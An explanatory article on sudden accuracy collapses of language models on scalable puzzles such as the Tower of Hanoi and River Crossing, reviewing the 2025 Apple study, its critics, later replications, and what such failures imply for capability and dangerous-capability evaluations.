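# Sharp performance cliffs on scalable puzzles as evidence about AI capability limits

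## Scalable puzzles, accuracy cliffs and three ways to read them

An accuracy cliff is a sudden fall in the share of problems an AI model solves as the problems grow. These cliffs are clearest on scalable puzzles, which keep the same rules but get longer or harder as one quantity, such as the number of pieces, increases. A language model may solve nearly every instance up to a certain size and almost none slightly beyond it. The pattern drew wide attention in 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported it in several leading models in *The Illusion of Thinking* and interpreted it as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning. Critics replied that the test itself had caused much of the failure. The same dispute can arise whenever a developer or a government takes a failed test as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

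### The Tower of Hanoi

The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that the French mathematician Édouard Lucas published in 1883. It has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg. Each move takes the top disk from one peg and places it on another, and a disk may never land on a smaller one.

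The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. The largest disk can move to its destination only when all the other disks are on the spare peg, so the player has to move the N − 1 smaller disks there, move the largest disk once, and then move the smaller disks on top of it. If M(N) is the minimum number of moves, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, and since M(1) = 1, this works out to 2^N − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023, and twenty take more than a million.

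The solution gets longer very fast, but the individual moves do not get harder. One short procedure solves every size, and a simple rule picks the next move from any position along the way. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply to the Apple study, Lawsen (2025) emphasizes that the number of moves measures how much a solver has to write down, which is a poor guide to how much it has to work out.

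### Why evaluators use scalable puzzles

Once fixed test questions are on the internet, they tend to end up in the text developers use to train new models, so a high score may reflect memory. A puzzle generator avoids this by producing new instances on demand. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) built 44 such generators for *BeyondBench* and put the number of possible Sudoku instances alone above 10^20. The standard Tower of Hanoi has only one instance for each number of disks, so BeyondBench varies the names of the pegs and the starting position. That protects against a memorised answer but not against a memorised method, and many programming textbooks give the method for Hanoi. Srivastava and colleagues accept this because learning a general method is what they want to measure.

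Checking is also easy and objective. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical checker for Hanoi. The model returns a list of moves, each naming a disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. The checker replays the moves in order and fails the answer at the first one that names a disk not on top of its peg or puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The answer passes if the replay ends with the full stack on the target peg, and a fluent explanation earns no credit.

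The main attraction of scalable puzzles is the difficulty parameter, the number an evaluator changes to make the puzzle harder. In Hanoi it is the number of disks. In other puzzles it may be the number of people crossing a river or the number of random turns used to scramble a Rubik's Cube. Everything else in the prompt can stay the same, so a change in the score should come from the change in size, though changing the size usually changes more than one thing. An extra disk, for example, roughly doubles the length of the answer, which also gives the model about twice as many chances to make a mistake.

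### Accuracy curves and cliffs

Most of the recent experiments concern reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer. Language models read and write text as tokens, or word pieces. The output budget is the most tokens a model may write in one response, including its working, and it matters a good deal for puzzles with long solutions. Srivastava and colleagues estimate about 12 tokens per Hanoi move, so listing the moves alone takes about 3,060 tokens for eight disks and 12,276 for ten.

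To draw an accuracy curve, an evaluator gives the model a batch of instances at each of several values of the difficulty parameter and plots the share it solves. A cliff is a fall in this curve from high to near-zero accuracy over a small range of the parameter. Utsho and colleagues place the "collapse threshold" at the difficulty λ where the curve is steepest, which is where |dAcc/dλ| is largest if Acc(λ) is the accuracy at λ. This locates a cliff if there is one, but it doesn't establish that there is one, because a curve that falls gradually from 100% to zero over twenty values of λ also has a steepest point.

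How sudden a cliff looks also depends on the horizontal axis. Suppose a model reliably solves the puzzle with eight disks but never with ten. Its accuracy collapses over just two added disks, but the solution grows from 255 moves to 1,023. If the evaluator plots the same results against the number of moves, the drop looks much less sudden.

The difficulty at which accuracy collapses depends on both the model and the puzzle. Utsho and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on nine puzzles, each with numbered difficulty levels. On the Water Jug puzzle, which asks for an exact volume of water using two jugs of known size, every model solved the first three levels, only Gemini 3 Pro solved the fourth, and none solved the fifth. On logic formulas, most models failed from the third level onwards, but GPT-5 Pro was still correct at the sixth. A model that leads on one puzzle can therefore fail early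 on another, so a single cliff is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

Researchers saw accuracy collapse on larger puzzles before reasoning models existed. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested the models of early 2023 on multiplication, on logic grid puzzles (which person lives in which house, with which pet) and on a problem of choosing numbers from a list. Accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the problems grew. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. Training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples made it almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but did not help it with larger ones. Dziri and colleagues suggested that the models matched patterns from their training data instead of applying the rules, and that early mistakes spoiled the later steps. The scores are too old to be evidence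 about current systems, but both explanations have come back in the debate over reasoning models.

### Three readings of a cliff

The first possibility is that the model lacks an ability that larger puzzles require, such as keeping track of a long series of positions. In that case, no reasonable change to the prompt, the budget or the tools would move the cliff very far. An evaluator with good grounds for this reading can treat the failure as a real limit of the current version of the model.

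Utsho and colleagues propose to recognise such a limit by the shape of the curve. In their view, a model that really follows an algorithm should get worse gradually, and an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. But they also note that a model which gets each step right with probability p will complete a solution of L steps with probability roughly p^L, and in Hanoi L doubles with each disk. A model that follows the correct procedure but occasionally makes a mistake will therefore also collapse abruptly, so we can't distinguish it from a pattern matcher by the steepness of the drop alone.

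A cliff can also be an artefact of the evaluation, where something other than the skill under study causes the failures. The answer may not fit into the output budget, the grader may reject correct answers in an unexpected format, or some instances may have no solution. The Apple study included unsolvable instances of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people share a small boat under rules about who may stay with whom. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat with four or more seats can bring any number of pairs across, but a boat with k seats, where k is three or fewer, can manage at most 2k − 1 pairs. The maximum for three seats is therefore five pairs, and the study went beyond that. A score of zero on an impossible puzzle is not evidence about the model's ability. An evaluator who finds an artefact has to fix the test and run it again before drawing any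 conclusion, and the model may still fail.

The instances themselves may also change in hardness. Some families of problems have a narrow region where every known method starts to struggle, such as random logic formulas at a critical ratio of conditions to variables. The best conventional software may fail there too, so evaluators should run it on the same instances before attributing the failure to the model. This explanation has little force for the Tower of Hanoi, where a few lines of code can find the solution at any size and the solution simply gets longer. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only that puzzle because a solution exists at every size.

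Several of these explanations can be true of the same curve. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) compared eight models on spatial puzzles in one setting with a strict answer format and two where the model acted one step at a time. In the strict format, some models' accuracy dropped sharply and irregularly. Acting step by step made the curves noticeably smoother, so the strict format explains part of the shape of the original curves. But at the highest of the five difficulty levels, accuracy was close to zero in all three settings. The paper calls this a "rigid capability limit". That fairly describes the results in these three settings, though a setting with better tools or more attempts might still give a different result.

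Small errors that accumulate over a long solution are hard to put in any one category. They reflect a real weakness, since a more reliable model would get further, but they cause failure only when the test gives the model no chance to notice and correct them.

### What a failure allows an evaluator to claim

Much of the confusion about cliffs comes from treating three different claims as one. The first, "the model did not do it in this setup", is a report of what happened. The second, "the model cannot do it", covers every reasonable setup, including untried ones, so repeated failures can't quite prove it, though one success would refute it. The third, "no known method does it efficiently", is about the problem itself, and whether it is true doesn't depend on language models.

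*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the first two claims can differ. It reports that leading models in the Apple experiments did well up to five or six disks, and then their accuracy dropped to zero. The paper's own system solved twenty disks, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake, using relatively small models that were not reasoning models. Each call to a model handled one move. The system asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other, and it discarded responses with warning signs such as a broken format. For this to work, the right move only has to be more likely than any particular wrong one.

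This result refutes the general claim that language models cannot carry out a long Hanoi solution. It does not show that any of those models could do it alone in one response, because the researchers had divided the task into steps beforehand and the voting removed errors that a lone model would have kept. A system of models and ordinary software produced the solution. Whether that counts depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and an evaluator concerned with what people could achieve with a model should generally count it.

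Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with fifteen disks. They were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen concludes that graders had mistaken a choice not to write out every move for an inability to solve the puzzle. The experiment shows that the models could produce the algorithm. It is weaker evidence that they could have carried it out themselves for 32,767 moves, and because the program is a textbook exercise, writing it may have required little reasoning.

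Blocks World is a better example than Hanoi for the claim about known methods. The player rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Lawsen points to earlier work showing that a program can find a nearly shortest plan in time proportional to the number of blocks, but that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method runs in a manageable time on all large instances. Including the word "minimum" in the instructions therefore makes an easy task hard, and a model that fails the hard version has failed at something that is also difficult for conventional programs.

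### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause serious harm or help someone cause it, for instance by breaking into computer networks or giving guidance on making a pathogen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes this from testing whether a model behaves as its developers intend, since a model that does so can still be dangerous if someone misuses it. The guide also warns that results vary greatly with the prompts, tools, time and user skill involved. Companies use these tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. Many of their safety policies name capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. In *Expanding External Access To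 Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use the term "false negative" for a dangerous capability that exists but that evaluators miss. A performance cliff can lead to this mistake. If a model completes short versions of a harmful task but fails on long ones because of the output budget, and the evaluator attributes the failure to the model, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs.

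## What the 2025 Apple experiment tested and found

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know why reasoning models beat ordinary language models on mathematics tests. Reasoning models might have learned to reason better in training, but they also write far more text per question and may have seen more of the test questions beforehand. Existing tests could not show which explanation was right. On MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, ordinary models matched reasoning models when both could use the same total number of tokens. On the AIME, an American school competition, reasoning models did better, and their lead was larger on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones. The 2025 questions might have been harder, but human contestants scored better on them, so the models may have memorised some of the 2024 questions. The researchers turned to puzzles because they could control the difficulty.

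### The four puzzles

Besides the Tower of Hanoi, the study used Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World.

Checker Jumping uses a row of 2N + 1 squares, with N red checkers on the left, N blue checkers on the right and an empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty square or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it, but it can't move backwards. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves, which *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives by counting jumps and slides. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps. Each of the 2N checkers has to travel N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1) squares. The jumps cover 2N² of these, which leaves 2N slides of one square each. The total is N² + 2N moves, or 24 for four checkers of each colour.

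In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river in a boat that holds k people. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people in larger ones. The solution's length depends on both N and k, and no single formula gives it. Three pairs with a two-person boat need 11 crossings.

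Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty third position. The player moves one top block at a time and has to build a single stack that alternates between blocks from the two original stacks. This requires taking both stacks apart completely, and the shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to N.

### Models and settings

The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, testing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They chose these models because users can read their reasoning. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort settings and of a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1.

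Apple's researchers collected 25 samples per model at each puzzle size, kept only responses in the requested format, and gave the Claude and DeepSeek models an output budget of 64,000 tokens. With 25 samples, each success adds four percentage points to measured accuracy, and a model that fails all 25 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 11% (at 95% confidence). The sample is large enough to detect a large drop in accuracy but too small to show that a model can never solve a puzzle.

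### Where accuracy collapsed

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Both kinds scored zero on the largest puzzles, so the extra reasoning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Both still failed on the hardest puzzles when the researchers gave them the same total number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any of multiple attempts succeeded.

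| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Size at which reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 moves | About 7 to 9 disks (127 to 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | About 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | No single formula | About 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to N | About 30 blocks |

The puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed varied by model and puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks, but its reasoning contained almost no correct solutions at eight. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine. In Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 solved only 44.1% of its attempts with four blocks but did not collapse until 30, so its decline spanned a much wider range of sizes than in the other puzzles.

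### Less working and no benefit from the algorithm

The reasoning models used more tokens to work through larger puzzles, but their token use began to fall close to the size at which accuracy collapsed. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most responses ended well below the output budget. Shojaee and colleagues took the decline as a sign of a "fundamental scaling limitation" in how these models think.

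The decline in token use is good evidence that most of the models did not simply run out of tokens, but it is weaker evidence about why they stopped. A model might write less because it has lost track of the puzzle or because its training discourages very long lists of moves, and a token count is consistent with both.

The researchers also put a solution method in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy barely changed, and the models failed at about the same sizes. If the models had failed only because they couldn't find a method, giving them one should have helped, so the researchers concluded that the models also have trouble carrying out the steps.

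This inference is stronger for the Tower of Hanoi, where the prompt contained the complete recursive procedure. The Checker Jumping prompt described only a general search, in which the solver tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. That search doesn't identify the right move in advance, and following it by hand can take many more steps than the solution. A model could therefore fail at Checker Jumping even if it executed each step fairly reliably.

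The researchers extracted every candidate solution from Claude's working and checked it with a simulator. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then kept going. In one two-disk Hanoi example, it found the three-move solution and then went over it repeatedly. On harder puzzles, Claude tended to find the right answer late, after several wrong ones, and beyond the point where accuracy collapsed, it did not find the right answer at all.

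In one River Crossing example with only two pairs to move, Claude failed in a different way. It rejected legal opening moves because it lost track of which bank an agent was on, then overlooked a real violation at the third crossing and declared its answer correct. Small errors have little chance to accumulate in a puzzle this short, so the solution's length poorly explains this failure.

### The first wrong move

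The simulators also recorded where each solution first went wrong. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 100 of 1,023. With twelve disks, it sometimes failed before move 50 of 4,095. For eight disks, the paper gives both move 40 and move 50 of 255 as the approximate position of the first mistake.

The earlier error with twelve disks is odd because the shortest solution for twelve begins with the whole solution for ten. Before the largest disk can move, the player has to shift the other eleven to the spare peg, which starts with moving the top ten to the target peg. The first 1,023 moves are therefore the same in both puzzles. If Claude had a fixed chance of error at each move, its first mistake should come at about the same point in both. Either the larger puzzle made Claude less reliable on the same moves, or the difference is partly chance, which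 is possible with so few samples.

Thinking helped the models get further on average. But at puzzle sizes where both versions of a model scored zero, the version without thinking occasionally made more correct moves before its first mistake.

The contrast between puzzles was larger still. Claude solved the five-disk Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but in the 11-move River Crossing with three pairs it went wrong as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues warn that a puzzle's formal complexity does not measure how hard it is for a model, so they mainly compare sizes within a puzzle. Formal complexity describes how the work grows as puzzles become very large, and these models failed on small ones. An 11-move River Crossing also has far fewer possible sequences to search than a 255-move Tower of Hanoi. The researchers suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the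 web, so the models may have seen few examples in training, but they did not test this. An evaluator should be equally careful about using a collapse at 11 moves in one puzzle to predict what will happen in another.

### What the revision removed

The paper first appeared in June 2025 and was later revised for publication at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The revised version leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, because of concerns about the output budget, and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which need a larger boat. It also adds replies to critics, including a test without random sampling of the models' words.

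These cuts don't change the main results, because the models had already failed at smaller sizes. It is less clear how far the results apply outside puzzles. Press coverage, such as The Decoder's *Apple study finds "a fundamental scaling limitation" in reasoning models' thinking abilities*, reported the suggestion that the design of reasoning models might need rethinking. It also noted that puzzles test only a narrow part of reasoning, a limitation the revised paper acknowledges.

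### Later results on the same puzzles

Several groups have since found a similar limit in the Tower of Hanoi. In October 2025, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* put the limit at roughly seven to eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 when the model had to write the full solution in one response. The tests stopped at eight disks. The Decoder reported that a Spanish team split the puzzle into smaller parts for models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which worked reasonably well up to seven disks but broke down at eight.

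*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varied the length of the answer while keeping the puzzle at ten disks. The models had to give only the first c moves, and the experimenters shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased, so a longer answer alone is enough to produce a cliff. The paper attributes the collapse to an accumulation of small random errors.

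In an April 2026 study, Utsho and colleagues tested six newer models on three of the four Apple puzzles. All six solved the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. In Checker Jumping, several models failed from the second level. GPT-5 Pro lasted longest, but no model got through the highest levels. In River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable, while the other four often failed from the second level onwards. The levels are the study's own scale, so "level 4" does not mean four disks or four pairs.

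The clearest sign of movement comes from Checker Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested four reasoning models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low effort. They put the best strategy in the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out, and allowed no outside tools. Asking for one move at a time, with only the current position in the prompt, generally worked better than asking for the whole solution in one response. But a model working one move at a time cannot recover from a mistake. With eleven checkers of each colour, o4-mini succeeded in 14% of runs, and with twelve it never did. Voting among repeated answers raised these figures to 76% and 16%.

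The method that gives the paper its name does better by looking ahead. It asks for the next move several times and accepts the answer if all the responses agree. If they disagree, it asks the model to write out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before, and counts the votes for the disputed move until one option leads by three. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with thirteen checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 solved every run with thirteen to sixteen checkers of each colour, and 80% of runs with seventeen, a puzzle that takes 323 moves.

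The models in the Apple study had collapsed at 24 moves, but the two results are not directly comparable because Pushkin and Abbé supplied a better strategy and called the model many times for each puzzle. Their experiment shows that a system built around GPT-5.2 can solve much larger instances, but it doesn't show how large an instance GPT-5.2 could solve in a single response.

At most positions in Checker Jumping the models were almost always right, but at a few they were wrong more than half the time. o4-mini had such positions from twelve checkers of each colour, and GPT-5.2 had them at fifteen. Voting cannot fix a mistake that a model makes consistently, but the difficult positions mostly differed between models, so a second model might get past them. o4-mini had no such positions in the Tower of Hanoi, where its error rate was at most 8% on every move with up to twelve disks. This helps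 explain how Meyerson and colleagues reached twenty disks with a system that combined one-move calls, voting and a filter for suspicious responses. In Checker Jumping, one-move calls with voting stall, and Pushkin and Abbé consider it unclear whether such a filter would catch consistent mistakes.

When models must solve the Tower of Hanoi in a single response, most published cliffs are still at around six to nine disks. These figures come largely from 2025 models, and the newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.2, so they do not establish where the cliffs are for the strongest models of late 2026.

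### Cliffs on other puzzles

Utsho and colleagues also found that accuracy fell across their wider set of nine puzzles. Averaged over all the puzzles and models, the steepest drop came between the third and fourth levels. GPT-5 Pro answered about 80% of cases correctly and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. Sudoku was the hardest puzzle, and only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved even the first level. The models ranked very differently on the Rubik's Cube, where all six solved the first three levels and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the sixth.

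The position of the average drop depends partly on how the researchers built the scale. They designed the test to find a drop somewhere before level 5, which they describe in advance as beyond the capacity of typical reasoning models. They also did not raise the output budget for the harder levels, and they recorded a "collapse" whenever a model failed to give a complete, readable answer within it. Some of these failures may reflect the length of the answer.

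BeyondBench deals with this problem more directly. Srivastava and colleagues estimate how many tokens each puzzle needs and leave out those that would use more than 85% of a model's output budget. They tested 101 models, 85 of them open-source, usually on 1,000 instances of each task variation, or 100 for proprietary models. Most of the open-source models did well on the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. On the seven-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves, ordinary models made their first mistake at around move 23 and reasoning models at around move 89.

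Scores were also lower on hard tasks than on easy ones. The best open-source model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 93.27% on the easy group, which includes arithmetic and sorting, and 59.41% on the hard group, which includes Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 had the highest score on the hard group, at 71.68%, but its results include runs with tools such as code execution. Without tools, its overall accuracy fell by 16.81%.

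Not all of these falls are clear cliffs. Models solved 80–90% of Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid and under 10% on a 9×9 grid, but the larger grid has 81 cells instead of 16, and accuracy could have declined steadily at the sizes in between. On arithmetic and sorting, accuracy did decline steadily as the tasks grew. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points on a network must have different colours, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell from 100% with 12 points to 77% with 40. On puzzles that replace the digits of a sum with letters, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer.

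## Checking whether the test itself caused the failure

It is worth ruling out faults in the test before interpreting a cliff as a limit of the model. Such faults are usually easier to find than causes inside the model, and a single one can make part of the curve meaningless. The Apple study is a useful example because critics proposed several faults within weeks, and evaluators can now check most of them using the study's revision and later experiments.

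The best-known criticism is Lawsen's comment, whose first version, dated 10 June 2025, named Anthropic's model Claude Opus as a co-author. The Decoder reported that Lawsen meant this version, which was full of errors, as a joke and was surprised that so many people took it seriously. A second version corrects the main calculation, and some of the objections are sound despite the errors. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that the models failed largely because they had to work without tools. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication from the Spanish National Research Council, reran two of the puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

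### Does every instance have a solution?

The critics are clearly right that part of the River Crossing test was impossible to solve. The first version of the Apple paper included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, although a boat that size can get at most five pairs across. The paper counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure.

Mathematicians have known about this limit for centuries. The puzzle is a modern form of the "jealous husbands" problem, which appears in a collection by Alcuin from about 800 AD. In the early sixteenth century, Luca Pacioli noticed that four or five couples need a boat that holds three people. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) proves the limits for boats with two and three seats.

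The reason can be checked by hand. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, so whenever there are agents on both banks, each bank must hold only complete pairs. Let the boat have k seats, where k is two or three. When agents first land on the far bank, at most k of them can arrive, so at most k pairs can be there. Someone has to row back, and it must be a whole pair to keep the pairs together, which leaves at most k − 1 pairs on the far bank. The boat has room for only one complete pair, so taking one pair over and bringing one back gains nothing. The only way to make progress is for all the remaining agents to cross at once, and the boat holds at most k of them. The total is therefore at most (k − 1) + k = 2k − 1 pairs, which is three for a boat with two seats and five for a boat with three.

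A fourth seat removes the limit. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far side.

An evaluator can find unsolvable puzzles by searching every possible state, without needing the proof. Utsho and colleagues count 2^(2n + 1) ways to place n pairs and the boat on the two banks. For six pairs that is 8,192, which a program can search almost instantly. The search should use the same rules as the grader, because small differences are common. For example, Utsho and colleagues define safety only for the two banks, while the Apple rules also cover the people in the boat. Other puzzles have simple conditions for solvability. In the Water Jug puzzle, the target can't exceed the larger jug and must be a multiple of the greatest common divisor of the two capacities, so jugs of four and six litres can't measure out five.

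The reply to the objection is that the models Apple tested had already failed at about three pairs, which is a solvable size, so the collapse occurs at the same point even if the impossible sizes are dropped.

Lawsen also argues that the models received zeros for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible. That may have happened, but answering "impossible" is weak evidence that a model has recognised anything. When Khan and colleagues gave River Crossing puzzles to OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini without tools, it sometimes called solvable ones "logically impossible". A model that answers this way whenever it gets stuck would be right at six pairs and wrong at five. Evaluators can distinguish recognition from giving up by mixing unsolvable puzzles with solvable ones of similar size and giving credit for "impossible" only where it is true. Some puzzles could come from the list of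 variants on the closely related missionaries and cannibals puzzle that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, published in 1998. *LLM+AL* (2025), a study of reasoning about actions, reproduces many of them, including one with four missionaries, four cannibals and a boat for two that is labelled "unsolvable".

The Spanish replication used only solvable puzzles, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats for two, three or four people. Gemini 2.5 Pro made ten attempts at each setting. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which the models in the Apple paper collapsed, and it reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four.

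The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a model needs almost no search once it finds the pattern. One pair can ferry all the others across by repeating the same two trips, which takes 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. The hardest settings were four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, where Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often, even though five pairs can cross in only 11 trips. Five is the largest number of pairs that can cross in a three-seat boat, and very few plans work at that size. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* suggests in its discussion that larger groups with a three-seat boat have more solutions and become easier again, which contradicts the paper's own solvability rule.

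An evaluator who changes the boat's capacity while plotting accuracy against the number of pairs can therefore produce almost any curve. The number of pairs is a sensible measure of difficulty only if the capacity stays fixed, and a boat with two or three seats leaves very few puzzle sizes to test.

### Does the answer fit the output budget?

In the first version of the comment, Lawsen claimed that the larger Tower of Hanoi answers could not fit into the output budget. Lawsen assumed that a model had to write out the whole sequence of moves again at every step, at 5 tokens a move, which comes to about 5(2^N − 1)² tokens for N disks. Lawsen concluded that a budget of 64,000 tokens allowed no more than seven or eight disks, which is roughly where accuracy collapsed.

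But the Apple prompt asks for one list with one entry for each move, so the answer grows in proportion to the number of moves. Lawsen's second version makes this correction and counts 10 tokens a move. The two counts are very far apart:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 10 a move | Tokens under the first formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 630 | about 20,000 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | about 81,000 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | about 325,000 |
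| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | about 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 335 million |

On the corrected count, solutions for up to 12 disks fit within the 64,000-token budget. An eight-disk solution needs about 4% of the budget, so the budget cannot explain a collapse at that size. The Apple results also contradict the first formula, which puts an eight-disk solution at five times the budget, because DeepSeek-R1 sometimes succeeded at that size. The formula doesn't support the comment's own conclusion either, since a seven-disk solution would already exceed the budget.

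The models' working has to fit into the same budget, and the prompt required a complete list of moves for every solution they considered. At eight disks, the budget has room for 25 complete lists. At 12 disks, a model that writes the list once in its working and again in its answer needs about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the budget. The budget was therefore a problem at the top of the original range.

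Khan and colleagues count 8 tokens a move, which puts the limit at 13 disks. They say this matches the sizes at which the models in Apple's tests failed, but those models collapsed at seven to nine disks. They add that the working takes 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately difficult puzzles. This lowers the limit slightly, but a model that used 20,000 tokens of working on eight disks would still have well over half its budget left.

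The count depends on the answer format, so an evaluator has to redo it for each test. Pushkin and Abbé, for instance, ask for each move and the position after it, which makes the answer much longer. It also helps to report how many responses reached the limit. In the Apple study, most did not.

After the correction, the budget argument becomes a claim that models choose to stop before the budget runs out. A Twitter user who repeated the Hanoi test had posted a response in which the model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen takes this to mean that models can produce the solution but stop before writing all of it out. If so, the cliff would come from poor elicitation, meaning that the evaluator's prompts, tools and retries did not bring out the model's best performance. A firmer instruction to finish might be enough to move the cliff.

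Voluntary stopping probably accounts for some failures on very large puzzles. It is a poor explanation at eight disks, where the full list of moves is much shorter than the working that models routinely produce. If models were only stopping early, their failed answers would be correct up to the point where they break off, but the Apple simulators found wrong moves long before the end of the solution. A model that says it is stopping to save space might also have made a mistake if it had continued. Evaluators can measure the effect by sorting failed answers into those that contain an illegal move and those that are correct but incomplete.

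### Does the prompt ask for what the checker scores?

The original Blocks World prompt specified the "minimum sequence of moves", but the simulator accepted any legal sequence that ended in the right arrangement. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, as Lawsen points out, so a model that follows the instruction may spend much of its reasoning trying to shorten its plan, which doesn't improve its score.

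The mismatch is real, but it is hard to say how much it affected the results. The NP-hardness result applies to arbitrary arrangements of blocks. The Apple study used one arrangement for each number of blocks, always with the same alternating pattern, so the shortest solution may well be regular too. The revised prompt asks only for a sequence of moves, and the revised paper still reports a collapse at about 30 blocks. An evaluator could measure the effect of the wording by running both prompts on the same puzzles.

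The original Checker Jumping prompt also asked for the minimum number of moves, but that requirement made no difference. Every complete solution has exactly N² jumps and 2N slides, so any solution is a shortest one.

The revision also made a small fix to the Blocks World prompt, which now states that stack positions count from zero. In the original, the model had to infer this from an example. A model that counted from one would have failed even the smallest puzzles, so this fault could have lowered the whole curve but could not have produced a cliff. An evaluator trying to explain a cliff should focus on faults that get worse as the puzzle grows, such as a limit on answer length or, possibly, a requirement to find the shortest plan.

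### Does another answer format change the result?

Lawsen's small test with 15 disks asked for a program in the Lua language instead of a list of moves, which would have taken about 328,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 all managed this. Lawsen reports only "very high accuracy", without success rates.

The main objection is that the program is widely known, so a model can reproduce it from memory. The result is also compatible with Shojaee and colleagues' finding that models still failed when the prompt included the procedure, since a model can know a method but fail to carry it out by hand. Requesting a program for a puzzle with an unusual starting position or an altered rule would be a better test, because the model could not simply recall it.

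Another option is to keep the list of moves but ask for it in pieces. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a fixed number of moves at a time, and each request started from the position the last answer had reached. The model made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks and still failed consistently from about eight disks upward.

The team also had two instances of the model take turns proposing the next few moves, with access to a shared record. This worked worse, and the pair began to struggle at four disks. In most failed attempts, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth indefinitely without reaching the goal. A more elaborate setup does not always bring out more ability, and an evaluator who had tried only this one would have placed the cliff far too low.

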